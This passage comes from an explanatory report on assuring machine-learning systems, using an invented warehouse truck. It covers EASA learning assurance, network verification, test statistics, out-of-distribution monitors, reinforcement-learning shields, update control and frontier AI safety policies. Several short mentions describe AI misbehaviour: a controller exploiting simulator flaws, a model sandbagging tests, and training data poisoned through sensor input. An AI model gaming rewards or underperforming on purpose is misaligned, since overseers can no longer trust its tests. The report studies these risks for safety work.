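A faster method is to stage conflicts that the camera is likely to miss, such as a dummy kneeling in dust or partly hidden behind a pallet. If the camera misses 300 times and the laser stop works every time, the engineers can be 95% confident that the laser stop fails in fewer than 1% of such misses, which is about the rate expected if the two systems fail independently. The result only covers the kinds of miss that they staged, in roughly the same proportions, so a shared cause that nobody thought of could still make both systems fail.

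## Narrow networks with fixed weights: proof, testing and monitoring

The truck's detector is about as easy to assure as a learned system can be, because it does one job and its weights stay fixed. Engineers can try to prove that such a network has a given property, estimate how often it fails, and add a monitor that reacts to unfamiliar inputs. Europe's aviation regulator has drafted a step-by-step process that covers all three.

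### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from the system's requirements through the design to the code, and the right arm runs back up through tests of the parts, the assembled software and the whole system. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA added a second V for training, which turns the diagram into a W. Existing standards still apply to the system as a whole, and a new process called learning assurance applies to the learned part.

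A warehouse truck doesn't need EASA's approval, but its supplier could follow the same stages:

1. *Planning.* The supplier describes how it will meet each of EASA's objectives and how the training work connects to the rest of the project.
2. *Requirements.* The team turns the operational domain into measurable parameters with ranges. Some matter only to the model, such as how much the image blurs when the truck vibrates. The model's range can be narrower than the truck's. If the detector is unreliable in dim light, the team can exclude dim light from the model's range, but the truck then needs another way to protect people there. The team also sets requirements for the data and for detecting inputs outside the domain, and experts review everything.
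3. *Data management.* The team collects, labels and cleans the images, and divides them into separate sets for training, development and testing. It checks the data against the requirements after every transformation.
4. *Learning process management.* Before training, the team chooses the type of network, the training method and the levels of performance and stability it will accept. It also confirms that the model can't go on learning in operation, which EASA doesn't yet accept.
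5. *Training.* The team trains the network, checks it on the development data, adjusts the settings and repeats this until the results are good enough.
6. *Learning process verification.* The team measures performance on the held-out test set and tries difficult inputs such as fog, sensor noise and images designed to fool the network. It also examines whether small changes in the training data or the starting weights produce a very different model, as happened with detector C.
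7. *Implementation.* Engineers convert the weights for the truck's computer. If a conversion step changes the model's behaviour, the team has to assess the change as part of training and verification.
8. *Verification on the target computer.* Engineers repeat the test on the truck's own hardware, explain any differences, connect the camera and test the assembled unit against its requirements.

Data management is probably the hardest stage to complete convincingly, because nobody has a good way to show that a dataset is complete. EASA suggests dividing the domain into cells and counting the examples in each. With six parameters, such as lighting and distance, and five bands for each, there are 15,625 cells, so 200,000 images would give about 13 per cell on average. With ten parameters there are nearly 10 million cells, and the same images would leave at least 97% of them empty.

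In *MLEAP*, a research project for EASA, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tried a range of methods for assessing whether aviation data are complete and representative. They identified more than fifteen factors that affect these properties, and found no method that could isolate even some of them. They still considered the methods useful for organising an assessment, but experts had to interpret every result carefully.

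### Rules and standards still in draft

EASA is turning its guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, responding to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the consultation was to last three months. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to apply this general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. EASA (2026) also opened a further draft of the concept paper for comment until August, which extends the guidance to other techniques, including reinforcement learning.

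The matching industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is also unfinished. EUROCAE, a European standards body, and its American counterpart SAE International are writing it together. According to their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed afterwards, and only software at Level C or below. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (June 2026) still listed it as under development. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, gives a target of 31 December 2026 for the standard and mid-2027 for a companion document on use cases.

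The limit to Level C excludes the networks whose failure would be most serious. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the committee hasn't agreed on any guidance for Levels A and B, and that EASA won't initially accept learned components at those levels. EASA also won't lower the level required of a network just because it is a small part of a larger system.

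The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. In one project, Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The network performs a Level D function, and the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins documented the network's design, operational domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed that this kind of evidence could satisfy its existing rules. Cofer works for Collins, but the example suggests that a regulator can approve a modest network without waiting for a new standard.

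According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that ED-324 puts too much emphasis on how developers produce a model and too little on evaluating the model they deploy. The FAA wants requirements for measurable characteristics such as expected error, confidence and sensitivity to small changes in the input. The criticism is fair because a supplier could complete every stage of the W with a mediocre detector if it set its acceptance levels too low. But measurements of the finished model also depend on the process, since a low miss rate is weak evidence if the team collected its test images carelessly.

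### Proof over a set of inputs

Formal verification can provide the strongest evidence about a finished network. It can prove that the output has a certain property for every input in a set, even an infinite one, whereas a test covers only one input at a time.

Many networks alternate weighted sums with a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A tiny network of this kind has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and one output:

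*y* = ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*)

Suppose *a* and *b* can each be anything from 0 to 1, and an engineer wants to prove that *y* is at most 1.5. The simplest method passes bounds through the network one layer at a time:

1. *a* − *b* lies between −1 and 1, and so does *b* − *a*.
2. After ReLU, each lies between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 2.

The bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the property, so the result is inconclusive so far. For *y* to reach 2, *a* would have to be larger than *b* and *b* larger than *a*. The method misses this contradiction because it works out the range of each term separately.

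The verifier can now split the problem into two cases:

- If *a* is at least as large as *b*, then *a* − *b* lies between 0 and 1. The other term is ReLU of a number that is zero or negative, so it is 0. *y* is therefore at most 1.
- If *b* is larger, the same reasoning applies with the letters swapped, and *y* is again at most 1.

These cases cover every possible input, so *y* never exceeds 1, which proves the original property. If the engineer had instead claimed that *y* is at most 0.5, the verifier could have refuted the claim with the counterexample *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.

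Case splits make proof possible, but each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs could have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical tools avoid most of these cases by calculating tighter bounds that account for how neurons depend on the same inputs, and by not splitting on neurons whose sign stays the same across the input set.

### From ACAS Xu to larger networks

The best-known early success involved ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Its original design stored its advice in very large tables, and researchers trained 45 small networks to replace them. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

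Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks in *Reluplex*. One was that the network must not advise that there is no conflict when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Their tool proved this for all 42 networks they tried it on. It also found a counterexample to another property, and some other attempts timed out. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every case quickly as networks grow.

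The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard benchmark at VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. Eight teams took part in 2025, and α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021. The networks in recent competitions have ranged from ACAS Xu's, with about 13,000 weights each, to an image classifier with 138 million. But network size is a poor measure of how much a tool has proved, because the problems for large image networks usually cover only tiny changes to a particular image.

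EASA considers formal methods promising for showing robustness but notes that they "appear to be limited to local evaluations", meaning checks around individual inputs. For the truck, an engineer might take one image of a standing worker and prove that the detector still signals a person if the brightness of every pixel changes by up to 1 part in 255. This proof covers an enormous number of images, but they would all look the same to a human. Even thousands of such proofs about standing workers would not guarantee that the detector signals a person who is kneeling.

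Formal methods may be more useful in the implementation stage. EASA expects that suppliers will need specific methods, such as formal ones, to show that a model keeps its important properties when engineers convert it to run on another computer. For the truck, an engineer could try to prove that the compressed detector's score stays within a small margin of the original's for every image in a given set. The proof would only compare two sets of calculations, so it wouldn't require a definition of a person, but it also wouldn't show that the original detector was right.

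### Why "contains a person" has no formal specification

Engineers could write properties for ACAS Xu because its inputs are physical quantities. "Straight ahead" is a range of angles, and "approaching" can be defined by angles and speeds. But the truck's detector receives a grid of pixel values. To prove that it signals a person whenever the image contains one, an engineer would first need a formula that picks out exactly the grids that show a person, whatever the posture, clothing, lighting and background.

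Nobody has such a formula, and anyone who did could use it on the truck instead of the network. A second network can't replace the formula in the proof, because the engineer would then prove only that the two networks agree, including on any mistakes they share. EASA makes a similar point about the data, noting that it is impossible to codify every possible background in an image.

The boundary of the concept is also unclear. If only a gloved hand is visible behind a pallet, a safety engineer would want the truck to stop, but an annotator might not mark a person. A written rule can settle many such cases, but annotators still have to recognise a hand to apply it.

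Engineers can build a three-dimensional computer model of a worker, let its height, posture and distance vary within stated ranges, and try to prove that the detector recognises the worker in every image the graphics program can produce. Such a proof could cover kneeling, but it applies only to rendered workers. A real worker may wear a torn jacket or be half covered in plastic wrap, and only tests with real images can show whether such differences affect detection.

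### How many encounters without a miss

The requirement that the detector miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters therefore needs statistical evidence. EASA asks applicants for a generalisation bound, which is a limit on how much worse a model may perform in operation than it did in development. One approach calculates this from the training data alone:

gap < √((*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*))/*N*)

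Here *N* is the number of training examples, *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and *d* (the VC dimension) measures how complicated a pattern the type of model can fit. Suppose *d* is 1 million, *δ* is 0.05 and the supplier has 10 million images. The bound is then about 0.55, so a detector that missed nobody in training might still miss more than half the people in the warehouse. To reduce the bound to 0.001, the supplier would need about 17 trillion images. EASA acknowledges that these bounds are often too loose for neural networks, and points instead to bounds from testing, which don't depend on how complicated the model is but require a large test set.

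The arithmetic for testing is much simpler. As before, a detector with a miss rate of *p* has a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of getting through *n* independent encounters without a miss. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.001, this is −2.9957/−0.0010005, or about 2,994.2, so the engineers need 2,995 encounters without a miss. For small *p*, the answer is close to 3/*p*, an approximation known as the "rule of three".

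The engineers can then claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. This means that a detector at or above that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this detector meets the requirement, because that chance also depends on how good the supplier's detectors tend to be. If nearly all of them are bad, many of those that pass will have passed by luck.

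A test that allows no misses also rejects many good detectors. The table shows how often a detector that misses only 1 in 5,000 encounters would pass different tests that all support the same claim with 95% confidence.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance that a detector with a miss rate of 1 in 5,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 55% |
| 1 | about 4,750 | 75% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 93% |

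A supplier that is confident in its detector may therefore prefer a longer test, but it has to choose the test in advance. If it starts with 2,995 encounters, sees a miss and then extends the test to 4,750, a bad detector gets two chances to pass, and the overall risk of accepting one rises above 5%.

The calculation also assumes that the test encounters are a random sample of those the truck will meet. If the owner wants the same assurance for crouching people separately, the team needs 2,995 encounters with them. At the earlier rate of 1 in 2,000, it would have to record about 6 million ordinary encounters to collect that many. Staging them is the only practical option, but staged crouching may be easier to recognise than the way workers actually crouch.

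### Rates that testing can't reach

Testing is feasible for the truck's detector because the laser stop provides some of the required safety. Without a backup, safety targets can be far more demanding. By the same formula, demonstrating that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours requires about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying 10 hours a day would need about 82 years to accumulate those hours, and regulators want the evidence before the aircraft carry passengers.

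Butler and Finelli considered three ways round this problem. The first is to run more copies at once, which helps, but not nearly enough. The second is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers fix faults, and extrapolate the trend. But a program close to the target fails so rarely that collecting enough failures to check the extrapolation would also take far too long. The third is to combine several programs, but whether they fail independently is just as hard to test. Butler and Finelli were writing about conventional software, but their argument doesn't depend on who or what wrote the program.

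Road vehicles have a less demanding target, but testing against it still takes a lot of driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

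A large fleet can now cover these distances. At the same speed and hours, 3,000 cars would drive 275 million miles in about five months. But the test would put people at risk, so the company would need other evidence to justify starting it. The software would also have to stay the same throughout, or the company would need to show why miles driven with an old version support a claim about the new one.

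### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

EASA's basic requirements for a learned component include detecting when it is outside its operational domain, where the test results no longer apply.

Conditions that a sensor can measure directly are the easiest to monitor. A short conventional program can compare the light level, the truck's speed and the sharpness of the image with their permitted ranges, and slow the truck if any is out of range. Engineers can assure this program in the usual way, but it would not react to a worker in an unfamiliar costume under normal lighting.

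To catch such cases, engineers can add an out-of-distribution monitor, which scores how different an input is from the training data. A simple monitor treats low confidence from the network as a warning. Others measure how far the network's internal values are from those for the training images, or use a second network trained to reconstruct familiar images and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of something new. The engineers choose a threshold score above which the truck slows down or stops.

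No threshold avoids both false alarms and missed warnings. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), Liang, Li and Srikant tested monitors on a network that sorts small images into ten categories. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, a monitor based on the network's ordinary confidence wrongly accepted 34.7% of images from an unfamiliar collection, while their improved method accepted 4.3%.

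Monitors are worse at detecting unfamiliar images that resemble the training images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared many methods in *OpenOOD v1.5*, using a measure that is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation of familiar from unfamiliar images. On a large collection of everyday images, one of the better methods scored about 96% when the new images were clearly different from the training images but about 78% when they were similar. An image of a worker kneeling in an aisle that the network has seen thousands of times is likely to be one of the harder cases.

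False alarms would also be a serious problem on the truck. At 20 frames a second, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of familiar frames would raise an average of one false alarm every second. Limiting false alarms to one per eight-hour shift would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 576,000 frames. Requiring several flagged frames in a row would help less than expected, because consecutive frames are so alike. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would then miss more of the unfamiliar inputs it is supposed to catch.

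The safety case depends on how often the monitor reacts when the detector misses someone. Published scores don't measure this, because a detector can fail on a familiar image and succeed on a strange one. The engineers could stage encounters until they had 200 misses and count how many the monitor flagged in time for the truck to stop. If it flagged 120, it would catch about 60% of misses of the kinds they staged. They couldn't assume the same rate for other kinds, especially if the monitor relies on the detector's internal values and so fails in some of the same cases.

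A monitor can also help improve the detector. EASA wants learned systems to record data in operation, and the flagged images would give the supplier examples that its training set lacked. If the supplier retrains the detector on those images, it has to repeat the tests.

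## Controllers trained by trial and error, and models updated after approval

The truck's detector only reports whether a person is ahead, and its weights never change. Suppose the supplier adds a learned controller that chooses the truck's speed, and wants to keep improving both the detector and the controller after the owner approves them. The evidence for a fixed detector then covers much less of what the truck does. As before, the figures for the truck are invented.

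### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, observes the results and receives a numerical reward that rates them. Training adjusts the controller's weights to favour actions that lead to a high total reward over time. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, the York method for learned components, to such controllers and demonstrates the adapted method on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding.

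Some of AMLAS's usual evidence doesn't exist for a controller trained by trial and error, so the method needs adapting. Nobody labels the right speed for each moment, so there is no labelled dataset to inspect, and the controller learns from a reward meant to represent the requirement. The controller's actions also affect what it sees next. A truck that corners faster meets people at shorter distances, so recordings made with an old controller are weak evidence about a new one. Because a truck learning by trial and error could hit people, the supplier does most of the training and testing in a simulator.

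### Checking the reward against the requirement

A reward that looks sensible can still encourage dangerous driving. Suppose the speed controller earns 10 points for each pallet it delivers and loses 1,000 for hitting someone. If driving faster delivers five more pallets an hour, it earns an extra 50 points an hour, so the controller scores better by driving faster as long as this causes fewer than one extra collision every 20 hours.

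The owner tolerates one collision per 1,000 truck-years. If a truck runs for 4,000 hours a year, that is one collision per 4 million hours. At that rate, the penalty would have to be 200 million points to cancel out the reward for the extra pallets. But a penalty that large could make training unstable, because a single collision would outweigh everything else the controller had experienced, and the controller might learn to barely move. Engineers can find such problems by calculating how much of one outcome makes up for another in the reward, and by watching the runs that score highest.

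Choosing a reward is difficult in real projects too. *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a controller that brings an aircraft back from a stall or spin, and reports that finding a suitable reward was the main challenge. The developers first rewarded only the right flight path angle and level wings, then tried many other schemes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case, rewards its agent for keeping aircraft on their routes, keeping them apart, and avoiding excessive or oscillating instructions. Each term is reasonable, but an agent that maximises their sum may give up some separation for smoother routes. A safety engineer would want a minimum separation that the agent can't trade away.

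### Validating the simulator

A simulator can supply far more experience than a real warehouse. To support the owner's collision limit with 95% confidence, the supplier needs about 12 million hours without a collision. A thousand copies of a simulator, each running at 100 times normal speed, would simulate that many hours in five days. But the result would apply to the simulated warehouse, and someone would still have to show that the real one is similar enough for it to hold there too.

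The first step is to repeat the same manoeuvres in the simulator and on the real truck. Suppose engineers brake from 2 metres per second 30 times in each, with different loads. The simulated truck always stops within 0.80 to 0.84 metres. The real truck's average is close to that, at 0.85 metres, but three stops with the heaviest pallets are much longer, the longest being 1.14 metres. Those three stops matter more for safety than the average does. Even after 30 stops, the engineers can't rule out, with 95% confidence, that nearly 1 in 10 stops would be longer than 1.14 metres.

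The engineers should also compare the simulator with reality in the situations the trained controller gets into. Training rewards whatever works in the simulator, including exploiting its errors. If simulated tyres grip too well in tight turns, the controller may learn to take tight turns fast, and will then spend much of its time where the simulator is least accurate. The engineers must also avoid using some of the real trials to adjust the simulator, for the same reason that they keep a held-out test set.

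The air traffic agent trains in a simulator that bases its predictions on more than 20 million flights, which should make ordinary traffic realistic. But human controllers directed those flights, so the data may be less useful for predicting how traffic would develop after instructions that no human would give.

A drone called Swift was the subject of one of the best-known real-world tests of a controller trained this way. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that Swift had raced three human champions and won 15 of 25 races. They trained it in simulation, measured how the real drone's movement and perception differed from the simulated ones, and added these differences to the simulator for further training. The result shows that a controller can transfer well from a simulator to the physical world. Of the 10 races Swift lost, 4 involved a collision with the opponent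 and 4 with a gate. That may be a good record for racing, where pilots accept crashes in return for speed, but 25 races are far too few to support a claim about rare failures.

### Searching for failing scenarios

Most trips in random simulation are uneventful, so engineers also search for situations in which the controller fails. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) automates this search for a robot's learned navigation. An AI agent writes a scenario, a simulator runs it, and the agent looks at the results. If the robot does badly (for example, by crashing more than 24 times), the agent generates similar scenarios. Otherwise it tries something new, using a database of earlier scenarios as a guide.

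The results can go into a safety case as a log of failures and a report on the hazards found. In ISO 21448 terms, the search turns unknown dangerous scenarios into known ones. For the truck, it might find that two people crossing from opposite sides make the controller speed up to pass between them. Engineers should then re-create the scenario with dummies, since a fault in the simulator could have caused the failure.

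The number of failures found doesn't give a failure rate, because the agent deliberately searches for them. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, since the controller may be good or the simulator may be unable to represent the situations in which it would fail. For example, the search can't find the truck skidding on plastic wrap if the simulator doesn't model plastic wrap on the floor.

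### A shield for the truck

A shield is a verified component that checks each action a learned controller proposes and replaces any that could lead to harm. It is the kind of guard Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US aviation report, lists run-time assurance, the broader idea behind shields, among its ways to reduce risk.

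The truck's controller proposes an acceleration every 0.1 seconds. Before allowing it, the shield assumes the following:

1. The truck carries out the proposed action for 0.1 seconds.
2. It then holds its speed for up to 0.07 seconds while the brakes engage, which is the brake controller's worst case.
3. It slows by 2 metres per second every second, as it did in the longest stop in the trials.
4. Throughout, a person may walk straight towards it at up to 2 metres per second.
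5. At least 0.3 metres must remain when the truck stops.

For a truck at a steady speed *v*, the clear distance needed, in metres, is

0.17*v* + *v*²/4 + 2(0.17 + *v*/2) + 0.3

The first two terms are the truck's movement before and during braking, and the third is the person's.

| Speed (metres per second) | Clear distance needed (metres) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 |

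Suppose the truck is moving at 1 metre per second, the laser scanner detects the nearest object 2.15 metres ahead, and the controller proposes to speed up by 0.1 metres per second. The truck would then take 0.72 seconds and 0.48 metres to stop, and a person could walk 1.44 metres in that time. With the margin, the required distance is 2.22 metres, so the shield blocks the action. Holding the current speed requires only 2.06 metres, so the shield does that instead.

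Every action the shield allows leaves enough room to brake at the next step. So, by induction, if the truck starts with enough room, it will always have a safe action available, whatever the controller proposes. The proof doesn't use the controller's weights.

But the proof depends on its assumptions. If the brakes achieve only half the expected deceleration, the truck needs 7 metres to stop from full speed instead of 4. A person who steps out from behind a rack can appear closer than the shield allows for, so the shield has to treat every blind corner as if someone were standing there. The shield also relies on the same scanner as the laser stop, so the supplier can't count the two as independent safeguards.

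The shield also makes the truck's work take longer. At full speed, the truck needs 4 metres for a person who might walk towards it but only 1.64 metres for a pallet that will stay still. The supplier could save time by using the camera's detector to identify which objects are people, but if the detector missed someone, the shield would treat that person as a pallet and leave too little distance.

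Abeywickrama and colleagues use a similar component for their nuclear inspection robot. It slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and halts it at a higher one, ignoring the operator's instructions both times so that a person can't override it unsafely. Shields are well suited to limits on radiation and distance because a sensor can measure both directly. A rule against frightening staff would be much harder to enforce because a sensor can't measure fear directly.

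A controller that trains behind a shield may learn to rely on it, because the dangerous actions it proposes never have consequences. The supplier can deduct points for each blocked action and record how often the shield blocks one. If blocking becomes more frequent in service, the controller or the warehouse has probably changed.

### Aviation guidance on reinforcement learning

Aviation regulators are only starting to address these controllers. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only models trained offline on labelled examples. EASA's proposed regulations on trustworthy AI also leave reinforcement learning for a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

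Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, covers reinforcement learning. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, explains that developers have to show that the data, scenarios or knowledge behind a model are correct, complete and representative, and provide evidence that the model can handle new situations. For a controller with no labelled data, these requirements apply mainly to the scenarios, so the truck's supplier would have to justify its simulated corners and crossings much as it justified its images.

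The new issue also covers "advanced automation", in which people may be absent during operation. An independent oversight system could then replace the human monitor, in a role somewhat like the shield's. None of this is binding yet, and EASA plans a consolidation phase before continuing its work.

The industry standard is further behind. SAE International and EUROCAE have left reinforcement learning to the second edition of ED-324. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* lists a separate report, "Reinforcement Learning Considerations and Gap Analysis for ED-324/ARP6983", with a target date of 30 June 2027. As its title indicates, the report will describe the particular features of reinforcement learning and what the first edition does not cover. Likely topics are the requirements for labelled data and the lack of any label against which to score a single action.

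### What an update invalidates

A supplier that changes an approved system has to work out which evidence still applies. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose sorting the claims in a safety case into valid, invalid and uncertain after each change. The team then plans how to replace the evidence for the last two groups, by proof, simulation or manual review, taking account of the cost and of how critical each claim is. For the truck, the sorting might look like this:

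| Change | Evidence to redo | Evidence likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Ordinary and staged tests; tests of joint failure with the laser stop | Hazard list; brake tests |
| Same detector on a new computer | Timing; comparison of outputs with the old computer | Records of data and training |
| New speed controller | Simulator results; survey of path conflicts; detector tests | Proof of the shield |
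| Narrower aisles, no change to the software | Survey of path conflicts; choice of test encounters | Tests of the brakes on the same floor |

The third row is easy to get wrong because the detector's weights stay the same. A new speed controller changes the distances and angles at which the camera sees people, so the detector may still need new tests. EASA also requires an impact analysis when the computer changes, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, and the earlier approval doesn't automatically carry over.

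Regression testing means rerunning old tests to see whether a change has broken something that used to work. For learned parts, the total score can hide new failures. Suppose the old detector misses 20 of 2,000 staged encounters and the new one misses 12. The new version might have fixed 17 of the old misses and added 9 of its own. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 9 would occur about 17% of the time, so the lower total is weak evidence of improvement. And if 8 of the 9 new misses involve people carrying ladders, the supplier has a new hazard to deal with before release.

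Running the new version silently beside the old one is another useful check. Issue 03 allows such "shadow operations" as a way to gather data. They suit a detector well, because the supplier can compare both versions' signals on the same images. They are less informative for a speed controller, because the new version's choices have no effect while the old one is driving, so the supplier can't observe their consequences.

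### Predetermined change control plans

Reviewing every update from the beginning would be slow and could discourage manufacturers from fixing known weaknesses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets medical device makers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans, and the agency issued final guidance on plans for AI devices two years later.

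A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each new version, with acceptance criteria set in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol and the new version meets the acceptance criteria. The device must keep its intended use, and significant changes to the plan itself generally need a new authorisation.

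One of the FDA's examples is software that raises an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. Retraining it to give fewer false alarms could fit within a plan. If the new version could also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer would need a new submission to claim that ability, because the plan didn't include it.

The FDA has no authority over warehouse trucks, but the owner could ask the supplier for a similar plan:

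| Change | In the plan? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with more images of kneeling workers | Yes, with the source of the images | Release after the ordinary, staged and onboard tests |
| A more sensitive person signal | Yes, within a stated range | Release after tests of misses, false stops and sliding loads |
| Driving outdoors | No | New hazard analysis and approval |
| Removing the laser stop | No | New hazard analysis and approval |

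Small losses can add up over several updates, even if each update passes. Suppose the acceptance criteria let a new detector have up to 1 more miss in 10,000 encounters than the previous one, to allow for chance. A detector that starts at 2 misses in 10,000 could then reach the limit of 1 in 1,000 after eight updates. The supplier should compare every version with the original requirement as well as with its predecessor.

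Frequent updates also make it more likely that a bad version will pass by luck, just as trying many candidates does before the first release. Each version also needs new test encounters, which makes updating more expensive.

A plan sets the criteria before anyone has seen a result, which makes a bad result harder to explain away. But the manufacturer runs the tests and decides whether the new version has passed. The regulator reviewed the original device but may never look at later versions unless it inspects the records, so part of the effort a plan saves comes from having less independent review.

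### Learning during operation

Periodic updates leave time to test a fixed version of the model before it is used, whereas learning during operation does not. The FAA distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI and, like EASA, will at first approve only models that stay fixed in service.

One problem for the truck is the source of labels, since no annotator is present when the detector misses a kneeling worker. If the truck learns from its own signals, it will record the scene as an empty aisle and become more confident in the same mistake. After a month, the owner of 50 trucks would also have 50 different detectors, and a test of one would be weak evidence about the others. Anyone who could influence the trucks' sensor input might also be able to train harmful behavior into them.

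A supplier can get some of the benefit by testing updates automatically. Each truck would train a candidate model overnight, run it on stored encounters and install it only if it passed. This amounts to frequent periodic updates, and the FDA's guidance allows plans to include automatic changes and changes that differ between sites. The stored encounters would have to remain representative. That is hardest to ensure when the warehouse is changing, which is also when the owner would most want the trucks to adapt.

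Online learning is easier to accept where a shield limits the consequences. The speed controller could keep learning which aisles are busy at noon, and the proof about stopping distance would still hold after every change to its weights. The detector lacks this protection, because no simple rule can identify when it has failed to recognise someone.

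## General-purpose language models

A shield can protect people from the truck's speed controller because the controller does one job in one warehouse, and a short formula separates safe speeds from dangerous ones. Large language models do many jobs in many settings. The warehouse staff might use one to plan shifts, translate safety notices and ask how high they can stack pallets, while elsewhere a student uses the same weights to study chemistry and a bank uses them to work on its software.

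A general-purpose language model lacks much of what engineers relied on for the truck. It has no fixed task, so engineers cannot begin a hazard analysis or write a full specification. Users can type anything, so the model also has no bounded operational domain from which to draw a representative sample of test cases.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that a general-purpose model should have stronger assurance than a single-purpose system, even though it is harder to assure. The hazards of a general-purpose model depend on what people do with it, so its protections have to work in all circumstances. It also supports many applications, so it faces more demands than any one of them.

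### Severe harms and capability thresholds

Developers of the most capable models have responded by focusing on a few harms that would be severe whatever the application. They define how capable a model must be to cause these harms or help someone else do so, and commit to safeguards for models that reach that level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the policies it compares also set conditions for halting development if the safeguards aren't good enough.

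OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for deciding which risks to track. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas could amplify existing routes to severe harm, so OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also requires them during development.

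Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses two levels for chemical and biological risks. CB-1 covers making known weapons, and CB-2 covers making novel ones.

These policies replace parts of the conventional chain, but something goes missing at each step:

| For the truck | For a general-purpose model | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard list for one task | A short list of severe harms | Ordinary errors and slow harms |
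| An integrity level, set by how bad a failure would be | A threshold, set by what the model can do | How likely the harm is |
| A limit of 1 miss in 1,000 encounters | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A number to test against |

The requirement that a risk be measurable is practical, but a risk that nobody has a test for can be just as serious. OpenAI partly addresses this by keeping a second list of risks to research, which includes "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance in tests.

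The wording of the thresholds also leaves room for disagreement. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Two competent assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about how many systems count as "many".

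### Testing what a model can do

In a capability test, the model attempts tasks that resemble the dangerous task of concern. Testers usually need to relax its safeguards first, because otherwise they could mistake a refusal for inability. For example, OpenAI's published cyber results for GPT-6 Astra come from a version that gives defenders wider access, not from the ordinary product.

A success is more informative than a failure. If a model breaks into a realistic test system once, it has shown that it can. A model that fails at 20 tasks could easily still have a 5% success rate on such tasks. At that rate, an attacker who could make 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

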